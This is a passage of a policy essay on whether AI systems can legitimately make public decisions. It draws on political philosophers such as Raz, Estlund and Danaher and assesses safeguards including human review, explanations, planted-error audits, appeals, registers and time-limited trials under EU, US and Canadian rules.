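When both conditions hold, the directive replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons rather than serving as one more piece of advice. Suppose a caseworker has to judge whether each of 100 claims is sound. Alone she would get 80 right, while the system would get 90 right. They disagree on 22 claims, and the system is right about 16 of those.

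| What she does when they disagree | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 90 |
| Follows it half the time, at random | 85 |
| Always follows her own judgement | 80 |
| Overrides it only on the 6 claims where she is right | 96 |

Unless she can tell which six claims those are, she does best not to try to pick them out. The bail judges who did worse than their algorithm when they overrode it were in this position, unlike the 10% who did better. By Raz's test, the same algorithm could have authority over most of those judges but not over that 10%.

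The philosopher Jason Brennan focuses on the people who suffer from bad decisions. He first urged uninformed voters to stay at home and later argued that they should not be allowed to vote, according to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan. Brennan compares voters to a jury. Jurors who convict a man without listening to the evidence wrong him, and he has a right not to be subject to their decision. Brennan concludes that incompetence can disqualify people from holding power over others, even if competence does not entitle anyone to it.

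Together these arguments make a serious case for deferring to an accurate system. If a tenant loses her rent money because a caseworker guessed wrong, and the agency had chosen not to use a system that would have decided her claim correctly, the fact that a human made the mistake is a poor excuse.

The case is weaker for policy choices. Raz's first condition concerns reasons people already have, but citizens weigh hardship and overpayment differently, as the two officials with the rent claim did. A rent law has to be the same for everyone, so it can't match each person's weighting. The second condition may fail too, because a colony's people might be better governed from abroad than by their own parliament and still have good reason to want independence. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that sound results cannot fully explain a democracy's authority. *Legitimacy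 Democracy and Razian Authority* concludes that Raz's first condition is an inadequate test of a democracy's legitimacy.

A defender of Raz could fairly reply that the second condition already allows for the value of self-government. But someone must then first decide how much self-government matters, and no record of accuracy can settle that.

Brennan's argument has a different gap, because it supports taking power away from someone without establishing who should have it instead. If a caseworker is wrong half the time, her agency has good reason to take claims away from her, but it could train her or hire someone better rather than give the claims to a computer.

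### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better which ones they are, but he denies that this knowledge gives them the right to rule. He calls that inference the "expert/boss fallacy": "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" By authority he means a moral power to create duties to obey, which is more than the standing a risk score may have in an office. A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so rulers need some other basis for their authority.

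Expertise gives someone the right to rule only if we accept a principle such as "whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws". Estlund tested this principle in a debate with Caplan in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006). He argued that if it were sound, Catholics would have the right to rule everyone as long as Catholic doctrine was correct. He found that replacing Catholics with economists did not improve the argument, and replacing them with computers does not obviously improve it either.

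Estlund proposes instead that a political arrangement must be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. Some objections don't count, such as a racist's objection to equality or a man's complaint that a plan doesn't make him king. But a view can be mistaken and still be qualified. Atheists may therefore reject laws that rest only on Catholic doctrine, even if the doctrine is true.

In an earlier paper, *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund uses this condition against John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He grants that education helps people rule wisely, but points out that educated people might also share some trait that makes them rule worse. Even if reformers corrected the group for race, class, gender and religion, a citizen could still reasonably suspect a bias that nobody had thought to look for, because people who ruled over others in the past often had such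 biases.

This objection applies quite directly to AI. Amsterdam, for example, had not checked whether Smart Check treated parents differently from people without children. An AI system does have one advantage over Mill's educated voters. Auditors can test it on thousands of invented cases, though only for the biases they think of.

Caplan replied in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities also boss people around, and do it without knowing better. He added in the same debate that Estlund's condition comes close to a circular defence of democracy. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people around as much as a panel of economists would. He said that some bosses can be legitimate, but that "because I know best" is not a good enough reason for bossing people around.

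Estlund still thinks accuracy matters. If only fairness mattered, a country could replace elections with coin tosses, which treat citizens equally by giving none of them any influence over the result. He defends democracy as better than chance and as the most accurate procedure that all qualified points of view can accept, though he allows that other procedures may be more accurate. A properly conducted jury trial has similar authority, because its verdict binds the jailer even when the jury got it wrong.

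Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen gives a better reply in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, arguing that Estlund's condition may not rule out every kind of expert rule. If the law fixes the aim and anyone can count the results, a system's record might become so clear that no one could reasonably deny that it predicts better than officials. That could happen with missed court dates, but it is much less likely with rent policy, where reasonable people would disagree about what the system should be accurate at.

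### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

An authority that decides well may still shut out the people it governs. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher warned about "algocracy", by which he meant algorithms organising the information behind decisions and so limiting what people can do, not machines seizing power. He was more concerned that humans might be unable to understand how such systems work, even if nobody hid it, than about secrecy over personal data.

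He argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions because it leaves people less room to take part in them and understand them, and legitimate decisions must allow both.

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm assigns each new item to whichever shelf has space. The workers know why the company does this, but they can't find anything unless the algorithm plots a route for them. Danaher thinks public decisions could come to depend on algorithms in the same way, through a series of changes that each save time or money.

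Danaher thinks a state that treats people as equals must let them examine the factors a system uses, and not just tell them its general purpose, such as finding likely tax evaders. He also doubts that human review would solve the problem, because few citizens or judges could examine a complex model themselves. They would have to trust specialists, who would then rule in place of the algorithm.

People already depend on experts to explain many of the decisions that affect them, and most taxpayers could not follow the tax code. Danaher accepts this, but considers it a compromise that societies should overcome if they can. He does not want to ban the systems, since they may decide better and sometimes more fairly than people. He discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's suggestion that privileged groups may dislike automated profiling because they can count on human officials, but not automated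 systems, to be biased in their favour.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties owed to them. This seems largely right. An agency could use an opaque program to sort its post without giving anyone much to complain about, but if it used one to stop a tenant's rent money, she couldn't answer the case against her. Danaher's argument therefore still has force wherever people need an explanation to use their rights. That includes voters, who can't judge a government's rent policy properly if nobody can explain why its AI adviser recommended it.

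### Reasons that fit the person

Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari make a narrower argument about agencies and courts. They argue that these bodies exist mainly to carry out what an elected legislature has decided. Agency and court decisions are therefore legitimate only if they serve the legislature's aims, rest on reasons that link the law to the facts of the case, and make those reasons available to the people affected. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws on this argument for the principle that a public decision must connect the relevant facts and rules in a way the people affected can follow.

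Decisions based on machine learning can fail this test even when they are accurate. A model typically classifies a person by how closely she resembles people in past data, and often nobody can fully explain the result. Beckman and his co-authors compare this to fining a driver because she owns a sports car and sports cars are associated with speeding, when the fine should depend on how fast she was driving.

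Human judgement is sometimes just as hard to explain. A police officer who recognises a suspect usually can't say how she did it. The three accept this, and would also let a camera identify a driver, because nobody expected a reason for that step before. They would also accept opaque tools in an institution that remains open, which requires the government to give public reasons for adopting the tool and the body that hears appeals not to rely on automated decisions itself.

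In the rent case, the agency could legitimately use the score to choose which claims to check, if it explained publicly why it did so and the checks did little harm. Few people would call random checks illegitimate, and those also give the tenant no reason specific to her. But to stop her payments, the agency would need evidence about her own income or household, and a high score could not replace that evidence, however accurate the system was on average.

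Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that those in power are using it legitimately and with proper authority. Citizens could do this without following every calculation, but they would need to know who authorised a system, for what purpose, and what limits apply.

### What central banks and courts have in common

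Democracies already let unelected people make important decisions that most citizens couldn't check. In 1998 the British parliament passed a law giving the Bank of England control over interest rates. When the Bank raises them, some people can no longer afford their mortgages. But the government sets the inflation target, and the Bank publishes minutes of its meetings. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must write a public letter explaining why. The Treasury can take back control in an emergency, and parliament can repeal the law.

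The Bank therefore has a good answer to Estlund's question about what makes it boss. Parliament gave it one task, partly because of its expertise, and can take that task away. The Bank doesn't have to claim that economists should rule because they know best. Estlund's argument leaves room for this kind of delegation, since he is not sure he would want to reject the greater voting power of judges and appointed officials.

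Courts fit this pattern less well. Judges usually give reasons, and higher courts can correct them, but in most democracies politicians can't remove a judge over a verdict they dislike, though they can change the law that future judges apply. Juries in England and the United States don't give reasons, but people accept their verdicts, partly because the trial is public and the jurors come from the community.

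American administrative law, which governs federal agencies, shows how an institution can control experts it doesn't fully understand. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares the problem with delegating decisions to AI. An agency knows more about its field than the legislators and judges who oversee it, and may pursue aims other than the ones they gave it. The law therefore imposes several requirements:

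- Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be very explicit when it delegates questions of major importance.
- The agency must consider the evidence and give its true reasons, rather than plausible ones it made up afterwards.
- It must let the people affected comment on proposed rules.

Judges who can't tell whether a safety standard is correct can still check whether the agency met such requirements. Caputo writes about using AI to help govern AI, for instance to propose when a company must fully test a model for dangers. He suggests an accountable person might still need to accept or reject the proposal. The same rules could apply to a system that assesses rent claims, although he does not discuss that.

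In a 2017 article, the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr examined whether agencies may use machine learning under existing American law. According to Abiri, they set out conditions under which "regulating by robot" can remain compatible with giving reasons and with review by courts. Abiri also describes a warning from two other legal scholars, Calo and Citron, that agencies may in effect make rules by updating a model, without the public comment that a written rule would require. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* proposes treating some updates as rule changes, which would meet that concern.

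### Which conditions could AI meet?

The Bank's arrangement combines a limited mandate, stated reasons, outside review and the power to revoke. An AI system could meet some of these conditions more easily than others.

| Condition | Bank of England | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Limited mandate | The government sets an inflation target | Possible for a narrow task, difficult for a general adviser |
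| Reasons | Minutes and public letters | Easy to produce, but they may not be the real reasons |
| Review | Members of parliament question the governor | Reviewers can rerun cases if they have access and expertise |
| Power to revoke | Parliament can change the law | Simple in law, difficult if nobody can do the work without it |

A narrow model may meet the first condition better than an agency does, because engineers must state exactly what the model should predict, while legislators often tell agencies to act in "the public interest". But parliament or someone answerable to it would have to approve that target. A chatbot that a minister consults about everything has no such mandate.

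The requirement for true reasons is the hardest to meet, because a language model's stated reasons may not be the ones behind its recommendation. Human officials also invent reasons after the fact, and Caputo hopes research into how AI systems work internally could eventually reveal more about them than anyone can learn about officials. If that research succeeds, AI systems could meet the requirement better than officials do. Until then, a court could check whether the stated reasons support the decision but could not tell whether they produced it.

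A government could also limit the system to offering several policy options. The philosopher Jeffrey defends giving some power to expert institutions if their directives leave citizens several workable options. An AI adviser could present three affordable rent schemes and let parliament choose. This is better than a single recommendation, but the adviser would still have excluded every other scheme, perhaps including the one most members would have preferred. Members would need the right to ask for options it had left out.

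### A decider who is not one of the governed

A system that met all four conditions would avoid much of what its critics object to. A tenant could learn why the agency stopped her payments and appeal to a person. Citizens would still depend on specialists to explain the system, which Danaher regrets, but they already depend on economists to explain interest rates. An elected parliament would have lent the system its power, so nobody would have to argue that the system should rule because it is more accurate.

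Even then, people might not accept it. Abiri argues that a perfectly benevolent AI could still face a crisis of legitimacy, because people also ask what right it has to govern. The article recommends that institutions people already recognise make the rules and explain them in familiar terms, and that people have a credible way to challenge the results. These proposals address whether the public believes the system is legitimate. That belief can be mistaken, but a government that needs people's cooperation still has to take it seriously.

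However well people designed it, an AI would also not live under the laws it helped to make. For narrow tasks, this matters less than it seems to. Judges in London still hear final appeals from several Caribbean countries whose laws they don't live under, and a Canadian ran the Bank of England from 2013 to 2020. The Caribbean arrangement has critics, though, and Barbados replaced the London court with a regional one in 2005. So countries can accept outsiders as decision-makers while keeping the right to replace them.

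A judge in London has at least a reputation to lose and some idea of what losing a home is like. An AI system has neither, but a tenant may not care much if it decides rent claims accurately and people answer for its mistakes. She has more reason to care if it decides how generous rent support should be, because the members of parliament who vote on that also pay the taxes that fund it, may have children who rent, and must face tenants at the next election. *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* assumes that legitimacy requires at least a minimum of democracy, and concludes that handing certain forms of decision-making to AI would damage legitimacy.

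Members of parliament are sometimes remote from the people they govern too, and a voter whose party always loses may not feel that the laws are hers. But she can campaign, persuade others and stand for election herself. If the system set the country's priorities and parliament only kept the power to switch it off, citizens could still prevent decisions they hated, but they would no longer work out, by arguing with each other, what they owe to tenants and taxpayers. Someone who thinks politics is only a way of getting good results may consider this a small loss, but greater accuracy would not make up for it in the eyes of someone who thinks people are owed self-government.

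## Which safeguards keep people in charge, and do they work?

To stay in charge of a computer's recommendations, citizens need more than a legal right to switch the system off. Governments mostly rely on a person to check the output, but the evidence that this works is mixed. They also require measures that researchers have barely tested. Making people decide before they see the computer's answer did well in an experiment, but the main rules in the European Union (EU), the United States and Canada do not include this measure.

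| Safeguard | Do EU, US or Canadian rules require it? | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Yes | Tested, with mixed results |
| Explanations | Yes | Tested, and helpful mainly when the reader can check them |
| Judging before seeing the output | No | Reduced over-reliance in an experiment |
| Random audits of agreement | Not specifically | Would reveal careless review, but little tested in government |
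| Appeal to a person | Yes | Corrects single cases, often without changing the system |
| Public registers and impact assessments | Yes | Required, but hardly tested |
| Trials with an end date | In part | A trial led Amsterdam to drop a weak system |
| Citizens' deliberation on objectives | No | Tested in experiments, but not on government AI |

### What a reviewer needs

Human oversight is meant to combine a computer's speed with a person's ability to notice the unusual case. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The caseworker with the rent claim lacks causal power if only her manager can cancel an investigation. She lacks epistemic access if her screen shows a score without the records behind it. Her self-control may fail at the eightieth file of the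 day. Her intentions don't fit the job if her bonus depends on how many files she closes.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that the system's mistakes must also be detectable. If the vehicle register lists the wrong owner for a car, even an excellent caseworker may not be able to tell from the file.

Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that rely on human reviewers. He argues that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. He also thinks the policies make matters worse, because the promise of human review makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and its supplier avoid blame for the harm the system does.

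The evidence for the first claim is mixed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes cases in which operators caught a system's errors, and some bail judges improved on their algorithm. Green's second claim depends on what the agency would do without the promise of review. If it would adopt the system anyway, a modestly effective reviewer may be better than none. But if the promise persuades a parliament to approve a system it would otherwise have rejected, the reviewer has to be good enough to justify that approval.

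Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports its plan for human oversight. The public would then review that case, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. This process would be slow, and an agency that wants a system may present one-sided evidence for it. Still, it puts the burden of proof on the agency, which can run tests that a claimant can't.

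### When review reduces errors

Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. A reviewer checks every case, corrects 40% of the errors, and wrongly overturns 3% of the 9,500 correct results. She removes 200 errors and adds 285, so the number of errors rises to 585. The table shows how the same reviewer would change the number of errors from a worse system and a better one.

| The system's errors | Errors she corrects | Correct results she overturns | Errors after review |
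|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 270 | 870 |
| 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| 100 | 40 | 297 | 357 |

Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct results that she wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors when

c × e > w × (1 − e), or equivalently c / w > (1 − e) / e

At a 5% error rate, the right-hand side of the second version is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so a reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong result as a correct one. This one is only about 13 times as likely (40 / 3). At a 1% error rate, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely.

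A reviewer who improves decisions when an AI system is poor can make them worse once the system gets better, unless she becomes more reluctant to overturn it. People tend to adjust too little. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) describes many experiments in which people looking for something rare, such as a defect on a production line, took too little account of how rare it was.

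The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If the reviewer mostly corrects errors that would have cost tenants their rent money, and her own mistakes mostly let small overpayments through, her work may be worthwhile even though the total number of errors rises. In the example, the errors she corrects would have to be, on average, at least about 1.4 times as harmful as the ones she adds (285 / 200).

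An agency can also choose which cases she sees. Suppose 300 of the 500 errors are among the 1,000 cases the system is least certain about. If she reviews only those, with the same skill, she corrects 120 errors and adds 21, leaving 401. But she never sees the other 200 errors, which the system made with more confidence. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of how to check AI in public services, stresses that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, though it did not test how well reviewers perform.

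A simulation of American food aid shows the value of keeping some ordinary checks. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), an AI system flags possible payment errors and staff try to correct them. When the researchers assumed that staff corrected only 60% of the real errors flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target through AI-directed review alone. Adding ordinary reviews of unflagged cases raised that number to 24. But staff reviewed each flagged case only once, so any error the first reviewer failed to correct remained.

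### What European law requires

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, the person can ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, so a benefit claimant's rights depend partly on her country's legislation.

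Agencies might be able to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an official approve every result without reading the file. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and in this case a poor score nearly always led the bank to refuse a loan. The case concerned private lending, but by the same reasoning a benefits agency's risk score could count as a decision if caseworkers almost always follow it, even if the caseworkers are officially the ones who decide.

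These rights may change. A proposal discussed in an April note from the Council of the European Union (2026) would amend the data protection regulation and several other digital laws.

The EU's AI Act goes further for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Green's argument suggests that awareness of this bias may not be enough. Agencies must assign the oversight to competent people, a duty that survived this year's amendments, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

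In December 2026 most of these duties do not yet apply. The amending law, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Public authorities already using a system before 2 December 2027 have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly. Lawmakers explained in the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready.

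Lawmakers did not postpone the chapter that contains the right to an explanation. This right lets a person affected by a decision ask what role a high-risk system played in it and what the decision's main elements were. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that a claimant could use the right before then.

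Agencies probably cannot avoid the EU AI Act's high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. The Commission had not adopted the final guidelines by 20 November.

### Rules in the United States and Canada

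American federal agencies follow rules on AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In April 2025 the Trump administration's memorandum M-25-21 replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10, according to FairNow, a company that sells AI compliance tools. The new memorandum's strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions that can materially affect people's rights, safety or access to critical government services. As with the word "solely" in Europe, an agency could try to avoid these rules by claiming that its officials give the AI's output little weight.

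OMB's memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* requires federal agencies to provide human oversight and remedies or appeals for high-impact uses, and to publish a list of their AI systems at least once a year, as the National Law Review explains. Agencies must also have a plan for discontinuing any high-impact system that performs badly. They had until April 2026 to comply. They can still exempt a system from some requirements, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that they must now disclose such waivers.

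Many requirements survived even though the two administrations disagreed about much else in AI policy. Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace both memorandums to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. However, the rules bind only federal agencies. The bail scores in Kentucky and the home-care algorithm in Arkansas were state systems, so M-25-21 would not have covered them.

Canada's federal government has had a Directive on Automated Decision-Making since 2019. Before an agency uses a system, it must answer a questionnaire about the system's possible effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, and on the environment. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and the agency must publish the result. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. The directive therefore requires more human involvement when the possible harm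 is greater, but the agency fills in the questionnaire itself and may prefer a low score.

All these rules were written for decisions about individuals, and they barely address a chatbot that helps a minister choose a tax policy. A separate American memorandum, M-26-04, comes closest. It covers every language model that federal agencies buy and requires agencies to demand "truth-seeking and ideological neutrality" in their contracts, according to Fiddler AI's *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI*. One problem with this requirement is that reasonable definitions of neutrality conflict.

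### Explanations that a reader can check

A good explanation should help a reviewer notice when an AI is wrong, but it can also make the AI more persuasive. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) summarises three studies that help to separate these effects. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Chen and colleagues (2023) found the same when the explanation showed how much each factor counted, but people made better decisions when they saw comparable examples. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but that people were better at telling them apart when they had a source to check or could spot an inconsistency.

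For the rent claim, an explanation such as "vehicle records contributed 38% of the score" gives the caseworker no fact to check. If the screen instead shows that a second adult registered a car at the address in March, with a link to the record, she can open it and find that he moved out in April.

Lumbroso would also require every important recommendation to state a condition that would have changed it. The system might recommend investigating a claim because the car's owner still seems to live there, and add that it would otherwise leave the claim alone. An auditor could then change that fact and see whether the recommendation changes. This test would help even if a language model's stated reasons don't describe how it reached its answer, because it compares the statement with what the model does. Lumbroso illustrates the idea but doesn't offer controlled evidence that it works.

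### Deciding before seeing the answer

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to have officials decide before they see the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose ingredient swaps to make meals healthier, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thought.

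Findings about meals may not apply to benefit claims, and having caseworkers assess each file before seeing the computer's answer would slow a busy office. If a caseworker needs twenty minutes to assess a file without help, her ninety files would take thirty hours, which would remove much of the reason for buying the system. She might also stick to her first answer when the computer is right. That would have made decisions worse in the city where most bail judges did worse than their algorithm when they overrode it.

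A sensible compromise would be to hide the recommendation in one file out of ten, chosen at random. This would take her three hours, keep her skills in use, and show the agency how often she and the system agree when neither has influenced the other.

### Auditing agreement

A high rate of agreement with the AI can hide careless review, so an agency could have experienced colleagues reassess a random sample of the accepted cases without seeing the earlier result. It could also plant invented files with known answers to test the reviewers.

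Suppose an auditor slips 50 files with wrong recommendations and 200 with correct ones into a caseworker's queue over several months. She catches 20 of the wrong ones (40%, the c of the earlier formula) and overturns 6 of the correct ones (3%, the w). At these rates, her review on balance adds errors if the system is wrong 5% of the time and removes them if it is wrong 10% of the time. The agency could then retrain her, send her only doubtful cases or change the system.

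*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends using planted errors to test people who oversee AI in software work, and comparing their override rate with the AI's measured error rate. A reviewer who never overrides a system that is known to make mistakes isn't reviewing it. But overriding some recommendations doesn't show that a reviewer is catching the mistakes, because someone who overrides 5% may be choosing the wrong 5%. The paper doesn't report results from a benefits office, where staff may learn to recognise the invented claimants used to test them.

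Caputo proposes that American courts defer to an agency that has tested its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, instead of deferring to its general expertise. This would give agencies a reason to pay for audits, and one evaluation could support thousands of decisions. But a system that passes on average may still be wrong about a particular tenant, so tenants would need a way to challenge decisions in their own cases.

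### An appeal to someone who can change the decision

An appeal helps someone only if the person who hears it can consider new evidence and change the result. In India, shops that sell subsidised food have used the Aadhaar identity system to check customers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that when a shop refused someone food, no identifiable person bore effective responsibility for the refusal. A shopkeeper who can see that a customer is hungry and entitled to food is not much of a safeguard if he can't override the machine.

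Even a fair appeals process helps only the people who use it. Suppose an agency wrongly stops payments to 1,000 tenants, 100 of them appeal, and 80 win. The other 920 still go without payments, and they may include the people least able to write a letter or find a lawyer. Claimants rarely appeal errors in their favour, so appeal records also give a distorted picture of the system's mistakes.

Agencies could use each successful appeal to find similar errors. If a tenant wins because the system matched her with the wrong car, the agency can search for everyone it flagged through the same kind of match and reopen those cases. Under Robodebt, by contrast, officials corrected debts one at a time while they went on averaging people's income. An agency could also recheck the cases of a random sample of people who didn't appeal. If it finds nearly as many errors among them as among those who did,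 its appeals are missing most of the errors.

### Registers and impact assessments

The main argument for public registers is that people can't challenge a system they don't know about. The American inventory and Canada's published questionnaires let journalists and researchers see which systems agencies use. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems begin, European public bodies will have to assess how such a system would affect fundamental rights before they use it.

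There is little evidence that these documents change what agencies do. *Beyond accuracy* examined formal requirements and cautions that they don't show whether agencies comply, whether anyone enforces the rules or whether the rules work. Amsterdam's register entry still described Smart Check favourably long after the trial had gone badly. Registers are still cheap enough to be worth having, provided that someone outside the agency checks the entries.

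An impact assessment is more likely to change a decision if the agency completes it before choosing a supplier. Once the agency has signed a contract and trained its staff, officials have a strong incentive to describe the risks as manageable.

### Trials with an end date

Trials have been a better safeguard than paperwork. Amsterdam dropped Smart Check because of a trial, and a trial in Dane County showed that the risk scores hardly changed the judge's decisions.

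If a trial has an end date, the system stops on that day unless its supporters can show that it deserves to continue, whereas otherwise critics would have to persuade the agency to stop it. The agency should write down in advance which results would count as failure, because the Finnish project showed how easily a team can explain bad results away.

The trial also needs enough cases. If an office checks 400 decisions and finds 20 errors, its best estimate of the error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. By the earlier formula, the reviewer who catches 40% of errors does harm at one end of that range and makes roughly no net difference at the other.

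The law only partly supports trials. Each EU country must have at least one "regulatory sandbox" by August 2027, where developers can test AI under supervision for a limited time, sometimes in real conditions. But one aim of these sandboxes is to get products to market faster, so a successful test there doesn't show that a benefits agency needs the product. The American memorandum requires agencies to stop using high-impact systems that fail but, as far as its published summaries show, sets no date by which every system must be reassessed.

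### Letting citizens set the objectives

A system could pass every test described so far and still pursue the wrong aim. Reviewers and auditors check whether it flags the right claims, but someone also has to decide how many honest tenants the agency may investigate for each fraud it catches. A government could put that question to a panel of residents chosen by lot, give them evidence from claimants and investigators, and publish their answer before engineers build the system.

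AI might make such discussions possible on a larger scale. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues trained a language model to mediate between people who disagreed on political questions. Each participant wrote an opinion, the model drafted a statement the group might endorse, and the model revised the draft after participants criticised it. In experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and groups often moved closer together. The researchers got similar results with a representative sample of the British public.

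This is encouraging evidence that AI can help people agree on a text, but agreement doesn't prove that they chose well. The mediator also chooses wording that might unite the group, and a vague statement could hide an important disagreement. If half the panel would accept at most one needless investigation per fraud and the other half would accept four, a statement that investigations should be "proportionate" may satisfy everyone and leave the engineers to pick the threshold. The panel should therefore vote on the number and publish the minority's reasons beside the result.

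The experiments also do not show that a government will listen to a panel. Amsterdam did not listen when its council of benefit recipients opposed Smart Check. A panel would have more influence if the elected council promised beforehand either to adopt the panel's answer or to vote publicly on a different one.
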